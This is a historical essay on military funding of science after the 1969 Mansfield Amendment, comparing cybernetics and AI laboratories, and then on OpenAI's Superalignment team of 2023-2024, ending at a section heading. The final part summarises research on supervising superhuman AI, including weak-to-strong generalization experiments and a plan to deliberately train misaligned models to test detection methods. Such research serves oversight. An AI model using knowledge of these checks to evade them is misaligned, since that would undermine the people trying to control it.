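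The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), the Pentagon's central research agency, rejected no projects. Its director told Congress that he had already reviewed every project in late 1967 and early 1968 and redirected the programme towards military ends. The General Accounting Office had doubts about several of ARPA's behavioural science projects. One was to spend nearly $9.6 million on computer tools for behavioural scientists, and the office thought the project might belong at the National Science Foundation.

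GAO's figures for the whole review were as follows:

| Service or agency | Projects reviewed | Projects disqualified | Fiscal 1970 money in disqualified projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army | 1,579 | 64 (4.1%) | $0.4 million |
| Navy | 2,493 | 219 (8.8%) | $4.6 million |
| Air Force | 1,896 | 151 (8%) | $3.9 million |
| ARPA | about 400 | 0 | 0 |
| Defense Atomic Support Agency | 258 | 0 | 0 |
| All | about 6,600 | 434 (6.5%) | $8.8 million |

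The $8.8 million was about 2 per cent of the $379 million available for basic research that year. Most of it was already committed or belonged to the services' own laboratories, and the services cancelled only $2.2 million of planned spending. GAO warned that a single year's figure understates the loss, because the services usually paid for research in instalments. The 72 Air Force projects with fiscal 1970 money had received nearly $19 million in earlier years, and many would probably have continued to receive support. AFOSR fared worse than average, with 115 projects disqualified, about a tenth of those it was supporting.

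### The law, the officials and the budget

In April 1970 the House Armed Services Committee called the strict rule, section 203, "fraught with danger" because it harmed research that national security would need in five to ten years. The House voted in May to drop the restriction for fiscal 1971, while Mansfield and others hoped to restore it. In October Congress settled on a weaker version, which required only that research have, in the opinion of the secretary of defense, a potential relationship to a military function. The strict wording had lapsed well before the BCL's last AFOSR grant ran out in September 1972.

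The research budget was also shrinking for other reasons. MacArthur said that the department had to cut basic and applied research by 13 to 15 per cent in fiscal 1970, and he expected section 203 to cut less than that. If spread evenly, a 13 per cent cut would have removed about $49 million from basic research, more than five times the amount in the disqualified projects. Grant Hansen, the Air Force's assistant secretary for research and development, told Physics Today that budget problems were causing the cuts. He said the Air Force had used section 203 "primarily to establish which programs should be affected in budget reductions". GAO's totals support his account, although officials had a reason to make their own choices look unavoidable.

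The budget accounts for most of the size of the cut in fiscal 1970, and the law accounts for much of the choice of which research lost money. A review that affected 2 per cent of the money could still end a whole line of work. The Air Force disqualified 26 of its 27 projects in nuclear physics, on which it had spent about $12 million over the years, and the Navy dropped its programmes in fundamental and elementary particle physics.

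The law's effect is harder to separate from the caution of the officials who applied it. Section 203 covered only money from the fiscal 1970 act, but the department also used the test to stop projects funded with money from earlier years. Hansen defended this as following Congress's intent rather than the letter of the law. GAO found that 214 of the 434 disqualified projects involved no fiscal 1970 money. Some of these would have needed new money soon and failed the test then, but others might have survived until Congress relaxed it.

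Some of the caution predated the Mansfield Amendment. In July 1968 the House Appropriations Committee complained that the Pentagon was paying for studies with little or no apparent military application, and ARPA had already finished its own review. In *A Conversation with Dorothy Gilford* (2007), Gilford, who used to recommend research for Navy funding, recalls a congressman saying that the honeymoon with basic research was over. She decided not to recommend any project without a statement of its relevance to the Navy. Her interviewer dates the amendment to 1968, but it passed in 1969. If Gilford made her decision in 1968, she was applying the test before Congress wrote it into law.

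George Gamota, who later directed research at the Pentagon, also said that its relationship with universities began to weaken before 1969. Science for the People's *Resurgent Militarism in Academia*, an article in an activist magazine, quotes him telling a symposium in 1980 that the relationship had been strong up to the early 1960s and had weakened in the mid-1960s and early 1970s.

The dates of some cuts suggest that the Mansfield Amendment was not their only cause. *A Golden Age of General Relativity* (2016) says that the amendment ended the Air Force's support for research on gravitation in 1969, after thirteen years. But the Air Force did not begin its formal review until December of that year and was still deciding what to do with the rejected projects the following spring. The money for von Glasersfeld's project in Georgia also stopped that December. Officials may have acted as soon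 as they saw the new law, out of obedience or fear of Congress, or they may have been short of money and used the law as the reason.

The caution also outlasted the strict rule. After the act passed, the Air Force issued regulations requiring each research effort to have a direct and coherent relationship to one of its functions. Its officials also had to consider whether another agency would be a better sponsor and record their answer in writing. An AFOSR programme officer who wanted to support an unusual laboratory now had to give written reasons that his superiors and the auditors could check, which he had not needed to do before 1969.

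These regulations help explain how a rule that directly affected so little money could contribute to a much larger fall in funding. Gross and colleagues find that defence funding of university research declined by nearly two-thirds by the mid-1970s and never fully recovered. They blame political pressures, a wider category than section 203. Neither the one-year law nor the 1970 budget cut can account for the whole decline. The rest is hard to divide between officials' caution and later budgets, because both affected funding over the same years.

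### Who took over the abandoned projects

Emilio Daddario, a congressman from Connecticut, wanted any transfer of projects to other agencies to be orderly and take several years if necessary. MacArthur said that when projects failed the test at renewal, the Pentagon would ask the NSF or another suitable agency to take on the good ones and would cancel the poor ones.

The military reviewers often named the agency they thought should pay. They assigned nuclear physics to the Atomic Energy Commission and NASA, a rabies vaccine to the National Institutes of Health, and a study of violent protest in the nineteenth century to the State Department. The rabies researchers were in the best position, because the National Institutes of Health had worked on the disease for more than thirty years and already supported the investigator who ran the Air Force's project. A Navy project on radio stars had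 cost about $4.6 million over fifteen years, and the NSF already supported similar research. The Air Force panel hoped that the State Department would continue the study of protest, but the department had no comparable record with it.

Agencies that received these suggestions did not have to follow them. The government asked Congress for a larger NSF budget for fiscal 1971, partly so that the foundation could continue projects of high scientific merit that the Pentagon and similar agencies had dropped. GAO approved of this, but its report came out in June 1970, too early to show how many of the 434 projects had found new funders. Navy and Air Force officials were still planning to leave government equipment in place until they knew whether the researchers would get other funding.

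The NSF may have taken over ARPA's whole programme of materials laboratories, at twelve universities, in 1971 and 1972. The Portal Wiki's *Mansfield Amendment (1969)* reports the transfer, but it is a weak source, written by fans and inclined to blame a plot for the decline of American physics. It says the transfer happened because the Pentagon could no longer legally fund the laboratories. That is doubtful, since ARPA had judged all its projects relevant and Congress had then relaxed the rule.

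For most university groups the change was slower and less certain. *William A. Bardeen* describes how groups that had lost military contracts scrambled for NSF and Atomic Energy Commission money, and how university posts were very scarce while new funding caught up. There were also many more departments to support. According to Stephan, the number of American institutions awarding physics doctorates rose from 54 in the late 1940s to 167 in the early 1970s.

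Some civilian agencies were cutting back too. NASA gave up its electronics research centre in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 1970, and the Department of Transportation took it over. Of about 250 physicists there, only about 90 were expected to stay and work on transport. The BCL was competing in this crowded market when it applied to the NSF in 1972.

### The effect on scientists and universities

*Retreating from Science*, a July 2026 working paper by Gross and colleagues, follows the effects of the cuts well beyond the first years. It finds that the number of university scientists, PhD production and research output all declined after the cuts. It also finds that early-career scientists who had defence funding in 1970 were more likely than their peers to leave universities, and that many went into industry.

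The academic job market was getting worse for young scientists in general, so it is useful to compare the funded group with peers at the same stage. If the funded group left more often, the bad market alone does not explain it. The two groups may still have differed from the start, since scientists who took military money may have had skills or contacts that made a move to industry easier. The comparison also does not separate the reasons for losing military support, so it cannot show whether a particular scientist left because of section 203, a cautious official or a smaller budget.

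Some of those who moved to companies became more likely to take out patents, but Gross and colleagues conclude that the country did not gain overall. The cuts appear to have reduced science-based innovation in the related technologies, and they narrowed the American lead in fields that military money had driven. The scientists often found work, but their old fields in the universities shrank. Companies hired scientists without taking over all of the research they would have done, or the training of their successors.

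### Research the military could do without

Several of the rejected projects had little to do with fighting wars. The Navy had paid for fourteen years of research on preventing tooth decay through diet, and it dropped the project because most sailors did not serve long enough to benefit. The Air Force was paying for a study of whistling swans in Chesapeake Bay, hoping to prevent collisions with aircraft. The Army had supported work on Riemann surfaces, a topic in pure mathematics, for sixteen years because the investigator was excellent. Five Army laboratories had endorsed the project while saying it had no direct application to their needs.

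Until they came under scrutiny, such arrangements suited both sides, because the scientists got steady money with little interference and the services got good relations with able people and a chance of useful results. But a sponsor that can do without the results has little reason to defend the research when it becomes a political liability. Mansfield did not need to show that any of these projects was bad science, and the services could end one without finding fault with it, so a laboratory in this position could not protect itself by doing better work. The BCL's military sponsors were of this kind, since by Müller's account they never used anything it supplied.

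The military still had uses for university research. Foster told Mansfield that the department needed basic research in electronics, materials, oceanography and parts of mathematics and computing, as well as direct contact with the people doing it. The NSF, he wrote, would be "an unnecessary and ineffective middleman". He was defending his own budget, but critics of the military took a similar view of its motives. Glantz and Albers (1974), in *Department of Defense R & D in the University*, argued that the department designed its research programmes intelligently to meet the military needs it foresaw.

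Later evidence supports Foster's view. Gross and colleagues find that fewer PhDs entered the defence industry after the cuts. In the technologies most exposed to the loss of funding, defence patents that drew on science rose at first and then went into a long decline. The armed forces had needed the research as a whole more than the reviews of 1970 suggested, although they could manage without almost any single project. That need did little to protect any particular laboratory, because officials approved and cancelled research one project at a time.

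## Two kinds of laboratory under the same military patrons

The Research Laboratory of Electronics at MIT, which was funded by the military, housed both Warren McCulloch's cybernetics group and MIT's first artificial intelligence group. John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, two assistant professors of mathematics, started the AI project there in September 1957. By the late 1970s, AI was one of the most prestigious fields in computer science, while American cyberneticians had stopped holding conferences. The armed forces had funded both fields, so military money alone does not explain the difference.

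### McCulloch's group

McCulloch came to MIT from the University of Illinois College of Medicine and, according to the University of Illinois Archives, stayed at the electronics laboratory for the rest of his career. His section published its plans in January reports titled *Neurophysiology*, which list its members and sponsors but give no funding amounts. The table compares the reports for 1963 (by Arbib, Blum and colleagues), 1965 (by McCulloch and others) and 1970 (by Lettvin and Brown). The last came out a few months after McCulloch died in September 1969.

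| January | People named | Military sponsors | Other sponsors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 17 | Air Force (one contract) | National Institutes of Health, Bell Laboratories, Teagle Foundation |
| 1965 | 21 | Air Force (two contracts) | National Institutes of Health, NSF, NASA, Bell Laboratories, Teagle Foundation |
| 1970 | 22, of whom 11 were graduate students | None | National Institutes of Health, Bell Laboratories |

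The group had six sponsors in 1965. By 1970 it had lost its Air Force funding but had not shrunk. The 1970 report appeared only weeks after the Pentagon began reviewing projects under the Mansfield Amendment, so the Air Force may well have stopped its funding earlier for some other reason.

The group's subject changed more than its size. In 1965 it still had a programme of basic theory. McCulloch wanted to explain how the reticular formation, a network in the brain stem, commits a whole animal to one kind of behaviour at a time. He had tried treating it as a network of logic circuits, but the important questions were unsolvable in general and too laborious to work out in particular cases. He then tried the theory of coupled oscillators and found too little usable mathematics. By 1965 he was working on a statistical theory of how the parts of such a network reach a decision. His colleague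 M. C. Goodall was planning a general logic of observation and control. Most of the others did experiments on subjects such as frogs' eyes, cats' spinal cords and how plants sense gravity.

The 1970 plans have no heading for basic theory. Jerome Lettvin's team was about to experiment on single nerve cells from cockroach brains, and J. E. Brown's was measuring how the eyes of horseshoe crabs turn light into electrical signals. Lettvin still wanted to test a hypothesis about how nerves handle codes, but he expected this to be his last year on the problem. The National Institutes of Health could pay for nearly all of this as ordinary physiology. Funding from several patrons had kept a group of the same size at work, but its attempt at a general theory had faded after McCulloch was gone.

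### The AI laboratories at MIT and Stanford

AI research at MIT started with less. *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the National Research Council's history of federal support for computing, describes a spoken agreement under which Jerome Wiesner, the director of the electronics laboratory, gave McCarthy and Minsky a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch machine. In return, they helped supervise six mathematics graduate students whom the laboratory had agreed to support.

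ARPA funded AI on a larger scale. In 1962 it set up its Information Processing Techniques Office under J. C. R. Licklider, who had taught at MIT and thought AI was a key to better military command systems. Project MAC, an ARPA-funded scheme at MIT for letting many people share one computer, spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, with few specific objectives. That third, roughly $770,000 a year, was about eleven times what von Foerster requested from the Air Force in 1970 for the first year of his last military project. The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because the BCL had held several grants at once in its better years.

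McCarthy moved to Stanford in 1963 and founded an AI laboratory there. Two years later ARPA increased Stanford's allocation, which paid for better computers and five team projects. The third main centre was the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh, later Carnegie Mellon University, where Allen Newell and Herbert Simon worked.

ARPA gave this money without formal competitive review or demands for specific results, according to *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, a computing history column in Communications of the ACM. It went to people the agency knew well. Licklider rejoined the MIT faculty, where he ran Project MAC, and later returned to ARPA to direct the same office. The National Research Council reports that the leading researchers could work for 10 to 15 years with little pressure to produce applications, and that enrolments at every AI centre grew rapidly during the first decade.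 Philip Agre, who trained at MIT, later wrote that if AI was a servant of the military, it had "a wildly indulgent master".

The arrangement was also risky because the AI laboratories relied mostly on one office of one agency, whereas eight of the BCL's 25 grants came from civilian sources. The AI laboratories had few alternatives, since the NSF made few grants for computing research in the 1950s and 1960s.

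The money helped to create permanent posts. Minsky, McCarthy, Newell and Simon were all central to building the computer science programmes at their universities. At Carnegie, AI began in the business school and moved into a computer science department that later became a college. A department that teaches AI has a reason to replace an AI professor who leaves. McCulloch's post was in a research laboratory and had no such department to support it.

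### ARPA's new terms

Lawrence Roberts took over the Information Processing Techniques Office in 1969 and turned its support for AI into a formal programme with its own budget line. The Pentagon and Congress could now question that spending separately, so the office began asking the laboratories for interim reports and more tangible results. The Mansfield Amendment added to the pressure for tangible results, and Roberts and his successors had to justify AI research by its immediate use to the military.

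The law alone did not cause the cuts of the mid-1970s. Congress passed the restriction in November 1969, ARPA disqualified none of its projects in the 1970 review, and Congress relaxed the strict wording that October. Communications of the ACM misdates the restriction to 1973, just before the cuts. By the time AI projects lost their funding, ARPA was applying a stricter standard than the law required.

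Even then, ARPA's AI funding to MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon did not fall much, according to the National Research Council. The two AI laboratories outlasted the Mansfield Amendment partly because ARPA kept funding them, whereas the BCL's patron stopped funding it.

Robotics was one of the fields that lost military funding. In 1973 the British mathematician James Lighthill published a sceptical survey of AI that was especially critical of robotics. According to Communications of the ACM, Britain's Science Research Council had commissioned it to justify withdrawing money from a single laboratory in Edinburgh. A Pentagon panel that included leading AI researchers then raised some of the same doubts, and ARPA, by then renamed DARPA, moved money out of robotics. This hurt the Stanford Research Institute, which had produced lasting work on planning and machine vision while building a robot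 called Shakey. It is uncertain how much Lighthill's report influenced DARPA's decision. The AI researcher Saul Amarel maintained that the report "didn't affect this country", meaning the United States.

The other large loss was in speech research. In 1971 Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years to systems that could understand continuous speech, against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee. He wanted a vocabulary of 10,000 words spoken by anyone. His advisers reduced this to 1,000 words on a restricted subject, spoken in a quiet room by a limited number of people. Carnegie Mellon's HARPY system came closest to the target and may have beaten it, but nobody had fully settled at the start how to test the systems. Some of DARPA's managers considered the programme a failure. DARPA ended it without the five-year continuation that Roberts had intended, although Licklider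 said later that it had met its main objectives.

### How AI got through the 1970s

These cuts fell on a few famous laboratories, but the field had already spread beyond them. Membership was growing quickly in the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main society of American computer scientists. According to Communications of the ACM, the group had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978. The association as a whole grew by less than 50 percent between 1969 and 1978. Nearly 1,000 people registered for the international AI conference in 1977, and American researchers founded an independent AI association in 1979. The American Society for Cybernetics, by comparison, usually had fewer than 400 members after it reunited with its rival.

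Membership is a loose measure, because it is easy to join a society and a member may have no job or grant in the subject. According to the column, people at the leading laboratories may have had a hard time, but they may also have written most of the memoirs, which could be why later accounts describe a "winter" for the whole field.

The patron also began to get things it could use. From 1965 a group at Stanford worked on DENDRAL, a program that inferred the structure of organic molecules from laboratory data by following rules supplied by chemists. NASA helped to pay for it at first, hoping to use it to analyse material on other planets, and DARPA contributed later. DENDRAL and its medical successor MYCIN made "expert systems", which apply specialists' rules to practical problems, popular. In 1983 DARPA announced a Strategic Computing Program, planned at $1 billion over ten years, to produce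 an assistant for Air Force pilots, a self-driving vehicle for the Army and a battle management system for the Navy. Federal spending on AI rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988, and more than two-thirds of the 1988 total was for applied research. A former DARPA director reportedly said that a program used to plan the movement of troops and supplies in the Gulf War of 1990 and 1991 had repaid the agency's entire investment in AI.

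Companies were a less steady source of support. IBM had encouraged AI in the 1950s, but an internal report from about 1960 argued strongly against broad support for it. IBM kept working on speech recognition after DARPA stopped, and hired James and Janet Baker, who had studied under the DARPA programme at Carnegie Mellon. They found IBM too slow to make a product and left in 1979 for a subsidiary of Exxon, which abandoned speech recognition within three years. The Bakers then founded Dragon Systems, which they funded through custom projects, early products and government contracts, including DARPA contracts from 1986. In 1997, more than twenty years after finishing their doctorates, they began selling a program that could take dictation at normal speed.

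Industrial demand for expert systems came faster but did not last. Many firms selling these systems, or the specialised computers they ran on, failed, and funding for AI dropped sharply in the late 1980s. By then AI already had posts, students and an association. Industry helped the field grow in the 1980s, but its demand came too late to explain how AI survived the 1970s.

### Why AI lasted and cybernetics did not

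The National Research Council gives DARPA most of the credit, saying that the agency's generous and lasting support created AI as a discipline. The money bought computers, supported students and helped new departments to grow. But generous funding does not always save a field. The armed forces had also supported machine translation generously, yet American funding for it dried up after a damning official report in 1966. Patronage also does not explain why ARPA preferred AI to cybernetics. The agency funded AI research at the University of Illinois, though less than at the main centres, so the BCL's location alone does not explain the preference. AI's founders had closer ties to the agency, and they offered programs for digital computers, which ARPA already wanted for military command.

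Having a home department explains how AI found successors to its founders, which cybernetics mostly failed to do. But a department didn't guarantee survival, since the BCL belonged to one throughout its life and still closed. Nor does it explain how AI came to have one, since the subject started among mathematicians at MIT and in a business school at Carnegie. Computer science departments were new when AI joined them, and AI researchers helped decide what they would teach. ARPA's money made this easier, so AI's home department was partly a result of military patronage.

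Usable products are a weaker explanation for AI's government funding than they seem. According to Communications of the ACM, AI depended so heavily on government because it produced little with clear commercial potential in its first few decades. Its founders offered promises instead. In 1960 Simon predicted that machines would be able to perform any human function in an organisation in "much less than 25 years". Von Foerster also made large promises for his question-answering system, but the reviewers did not believe him.

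Cybernetics also produced something usable. The branch that Umpleby traces from Wiener into electrical engineering covers control mechanisms from thermostats to automated assembly lines. Much of its mathematics concerns how strongly a system should react to an error. Suppose a room is 4 degrees too cold, and at each step a controller changes the temperature by *k* times the current error, leaving (1 − *k*) times that error. If *k* is 0.5, the error falls from 4 degrees to 2 and then to 1. If *k* is 2.5, the room becomes 6 degrees too hot, then 9 degrees too cold, and the swings keep growing. The temperature settles here only if *k* is between 0 and 2.

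Control engineering kept much of this mathematics but mostly dropped the name "cybernetics". The main professional body for electrical engineers does still have a Systems, Man, and Cybernetics Society. Control engineering grew only partly out of cybernetics, since engineers were building governors long before Wiener. Its success suggests that the useful parts of cybernetics did well wherever an established profession wanted them. No such profession supported the general theory that McCulloch and von Foerster sought. But usefulness cannot explain why AI survived a decade in which it had few products to sell.

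Umpleby puts more weight on the cyberneticians' failure to agree on fundamentals. He cites Eric Dent's dissertation, which found that cybernetics and its neighbouring fields had departed from classical science in eight ways, including their treatment of causes and of the observer, and that each field had adopted a different combination of these changes. AI researchers agreed on more. Four of the first ten winners of the Turing Award, the leading prize in computer science, worked on AI, and all four favoured programs that manipulate symbols according to logical rules. A shared approach probably made it easier to teach students and judge their work. However, it did not prevent the cuts of the 1970s, and some of AI's best results came from people who ignored it. The Bakers' speech program used statistics, with no grammar or expert rules, when most of their colleagues at Carnegie Mellon thought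 speech recognition needed both.

AI and cybernetics were also rivals. Asaro writes that by the end of the 1960s AI had separated from cybernetics and neural network research, partly because of political struggles over funding and partly because it was becoming a discipline. Umpleby dates the split to the 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, for which McCarthy and his colleagues had adopted the name "artificial intelligence". He writes that people who wanted to understand the brain and people who wanted useful programs had little contact after that. Asaro's date fits the evidence better, because AI's founders were still attending conferences with McCulloch and von Foerster in 1959, and the 1965 list of McCulloch's section includes Seymour Papert, who later directed MIT's AI laboratory with Minsky.

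Rivalry helps explain why two overlapping groups ended up with separate names and funders. It doesn't explain why AI came out ahead, or why McCulloch's section, which had its own sponsors, lost its theoretical programme around the time it lost him.

### Whether one patron is enough to explain a failure

Dependence on a single patron does not by itself explain a field's failure. AI at MIT and Stanford survived despite relying on ARPA at least as heavily as the BCL relied on the Air Force, while cybernetics in McCulloch's section did not last, even though the section had six sponsors in 1965. The AI laboratories are an imperfect test because ARPA made its terms stricter but never withdrew its funding. Speech recognition is a better test because DARPA ended its programme in the mid-1970s and did not return on a large scale until 1984. Research continued in the meantime because IBM and a few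 other companies wanted the results and hired people trained with DARPA money. During a similar gap in funding, von Foerster looked for someone who wanted his laboratory's work and found one foundation willing to pay $16,000.

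## OpenAI's Superalignment team, 2023 to 2024

OpenAI's Superalignment team began with the kind of patron von Foerster could not find in the 1970s, one that said publicly how badly it needed the work. In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (5 July 2023), Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike wrote that AI systems much smarter than people could arrive within the decade and could even cause human extinction. OpenAI had no way of steering or controlling such a system. The new team was to solve the core technical problems within four years, by July 2027.

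Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, led the team with Leike, the head of alignment. Leike had helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that made language models useful for conversation. According to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023), he said most of his previous alignment team had joined the new one. OpenAI was therefore expanding an existing group and giving it a harder problem.

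The team expected AI to do most of the research. It planned to build a system roughly as good at alignment research as a person, then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up that system's work. The team divided the task of aligning this first system into three jobs. The first was to train it on tasks that people find hard to judge, partly by having other AI systems help with the judging. The second was to check the result by searching automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the model. The third was to train some misaligned models on purpose and see whether the checks caught them.

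OpenAI wrote in a footnote that success would require convincing other machine learning and safety researchers that the team had solved the problem. The company also said that it would share the results widely and that it considered the safety of other companies' models an important part of the work. Other staff remained responsible for the safety of current products, including ChatGPT.

### The pledge of computing power

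The plan depended on computing power, or "compute", and OpenAI worded its promise in two slightly different ways. It promised "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date to this effort" at the start of the announcement, and "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" further down.

The words "to date" limit the pledge to a share of the computing resources OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The South China Morning Post left the words out when it reported the pledge, and *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* (Salib, 2024) described it as 20 per cent of the company's computing resources. The difference is large because OpenAI keeps buying chips.

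Suppose a company has 100,000 chips in the first year and doubles the number every year, reaching 800,000 in the fourth. The table shows how many chips a safety project would get under four readings of such a pledge.

| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Share of all compute over four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of all chips, including new ones | 20,000 | 40,000 | 80,000 | 160,000 | 20% |
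| A fifth of the first year's chips, every year | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 5.3% |
| A fifth of the first year's chips, divided over four years | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 1.3% |
| The same total, mostly in the last year | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 17,000 | 1.3% |

OpenAI's wording rules out the first reading but fits any of the others. The team itself apparently did not know which one applied. Kahn's (2024) Fortune article, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, relied on about six unnamed people familiar with the team. One of them said that OpenAI had never explained how to calculate the 20 per cent, and gave possibilities much like those in the last three rows.

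All of Kahn's sources said that the team never received anything close to a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. But the pledge's wording made it hard to tell whether OpenAI was keeping it. If the pledge meant a fifth every year, OpenAI was breaking it from the start. If most of the compute was to come in the fourth year, OpenAI had to provide very little by May 2024, when it dissolved the team after ten months. OpenAI had also promised the compute for work on the problem, rather than to the team, and had said it expected many teams to contribute, so it could have counted other groups' work towards the total.

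### Weak supervisors and strong students

The team published its first paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), in December 2023. The paper addressed a problem people would face in supervising an AI system much more capable than themselves: they would be unable to tell whether some of its work was right. No such system existed, so the team studied a substitute in which a small AI model supervised a large one.

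The team first trained a small model on the correct answers to a task and had it answer new questions, some of which it got wrong. They then trained a large model, the student, on the small model's answers, including the mistakes. Finally, they trained another copy of the large model on the correct answers to measure how well it could do with perfect supervision, a score they called the ceiling.

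A student that learned exactly what it was taught would repeat its supervisor's mistakes. But a large model has already learned a great deal from the text it was first trained on, so the supervisor may only need to show it which task to do. To measure how far this happens, the researchers calculated the performance gap recovered:

performance gap recovered = (student's score − supervisor's score) ÷ (ceiling − supervisor's score)

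If the supervisor gets 60 per cent of the answers right, the student 72 per cent and the ceiling model 80 per cent, the student has recovered 12 points of the 20-point gap, or 60 per cent. If the student scored no higher than its supervisor, it would have recovered none of the gap.

The models came from the same family as GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model. Training the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as training the smallest. The student model outperformed its supervisor in almost every pairing, but how much it improved depended heavily on the task.

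The best results came from 22 sets of language questions on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment. Students recovered more than 20 per cent of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half. The researchers then changed the training to also reward the student for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradicted the supervisor's. This raised the typical recovery from about 25 per cent to nearly 80 per cent with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, but made results slightly worse when the student was small.

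In chess, the models had to find the best move in a puzzle. Students recovered more than 40 per cent of the gap when the supervisor was only a little weaker, and almost nothing when it was one of the smallest models. The researchers got better results with bootstrapping, a method in which each model in a chain supervises a somewhat larger one. Bootstrapping helped only slightly with the language questions.

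The third task was to predict which of several answers people would prefer, with the private data OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. Students usually recovered only about 10 per cent of the gap and almost never more than 20. Bootstrapping did not help, and *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), OpenAI's own summary, acknowledged that the confidence method did not work on this data either. The approach did worst on this task, which was the closest of the three to how companies actually align their models.

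Burns and colleagues found that students picked up their supervisors' errors, especially when training went on too long. Stopping at the best moment would have raised recovery on the language questions by 15 percentage points. But the researchers could find that moment only by looking at the correct answers, which supervisors of a superhuman system would not have. More encouragingly, larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones.

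The researchers called their methods proofs of concept and did not recommend using them in practice. They also gave two reasons why the real problem might be harder than the experiment. Future systems will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, so they may copy human mistakes more readily than the student models copied a small model's mistakes. The students had also been trained on huge amounts of text by people who could do the tasks, but there may be no examples of superhuman work to train a superhuman system on. Another weakness is that the researchers repeatedly checked their methods against the correct answers during development, though they held back GPT-4 itself and about half of the language tasks from this checking.

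Later researchers have been cautious about the idea. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tried several ways to improve the basic method and found possible signs of consistent improvement only from a version of the confidence method. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses mathematical analysis to trace the main limits to the weak supervisors' errors and to overtraining of the student.

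Outsiders, including researchers who left the company, could not repeat the ChatGPT part of the experiment, because OpenAI owned the data. But the basic set-up works with any pair of models of different strength, and OpenAI released code for it, so other researchers could continue with the idea whatever happened to the team. They could not easily have done this with a hand-built machine like the Numarete.

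### Grants for outside researchers

OpenAI announced a $10 million grants programme along with the paper. According to OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants*, the money was for technical research on aligning superhuman AI, and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was a partner. University laboratories, non-profits and individual researchers could apply for between $100,000 and $2 million. Graduate students could apply for a $150,000 fellowship, half for living expenses and half for computing and other research costs. Applicants did not need experience in alignment, and OpenAI promised to answer within four weeks of the deadline.

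The grants covered subjects well beyond the team's own paper, including interpretability, the use of AI systems to help people judge other systems' work, and ways of testing whether the reasoning a model writes out is the reasoning it uses. A student trained in one of these subjects could work on it for any employer, so the grants were more likely than the team itself to establish the field outside OpenAI.

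The amounts were modest for that purpose. The whole programme could have paid for 66 student fellowships or five of the largest grants. A doctorate takes several years, but OpenAI initially offered the fellowship for only one and said it hoped to continue if things went well. It also preferred to pay the computing money directly to students rather than through their universities, which let students decide how to use it but left the universities with little to keep afterwards.

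It is unclear how much of the money was OpenAI's. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants* claimed that at least half came from Schmidt Futures, Schmidt's philanthropic organisation, and that OpenAI publicised and administered the programme, but gave no evidence for the split. If the claim is right, the field had a second funder, but applicants still had to go through OpenAI.

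### The board crisis and Sutskever's absence

The board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Sutskever, who sat on the board, voted for the dismissal and told Altman about it. When the staff rebelled, Sutskever wrote publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal. Altman returned within days, and Sutskever and others who had voted against him left the board.

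In 2026, witnesses testified about the board's reasons at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Former board member McCauley said the board had doubted whether it could trust what Altman told it, and she described his resistance to oversight (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Mira Murati, the chief technology officer at the time of the crisis, testified that Altman would say one thing to one person and the opposite to another (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). The jury rejected Musk's claims (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). The testimony explains why the board distrusted Altman, but it does not show that the board acted because of anything that had happened to the Superalignment team.

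As an immediate result, the team lost one of its two leaders. Sutskever never returned to work, although he did not formally leave until May 2024. Some reports said he was still helping to lead the team from a distance, but Kahn's sources denied this and said he had no access to its work and no part in directing it after late November. By their account, he had already stopped leading the team when the weak-to-strong paper appeared with his name on it.

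Leike's position during the crisis is less clear. Fast Company Middle East noted that his name was missing from the letter in which employees threatened to follow Altman out of the company. It suggested that his problems with Altman went back further, but the missing signature is weak evidence for that.

### The refused requests

Kahn's sources gave the most detailed account of the team's trouble getting compute. OpenAI divided its computing power among its teams every quarter, and researchers could request extra, or "flex", compute between those decisions. The sources said the Superalignment team got far less than its promised share in the regular budget, and managers routinely turned down its flex requests. They said Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, relayed the refusals and Murati was among those who made the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not answer Kahn's request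 for comment.

After resigning, Leike wrote on X that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled for compute. His posts supported the sources' claim of a shortage, but not their estimate of its size or their account of who made the decisions.

The sources differed on when the team's compute shortage began. Five said it became worse after the board crisis, while another said it had troubled the team from the beginning, before Sutskever voted against Altman. Both accounts can be true, but if the shortage began in the summer of 2023, revenge for the vote cannot fully explain it. The company may have wanted the chips for other work all along.

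Several sources thought Sutskever was the only member of the team with enough influence in the company to win arguments over compute. The BCL had similarly depended on Wooster and Swanson at the Air Force. When they were removed, von Foerster lost his funding but continued to lead the laboratory. The Superalignment team lost both its leader and its protector when Sutskever stopped coming to work.

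### The resignations and OpenAI's answer

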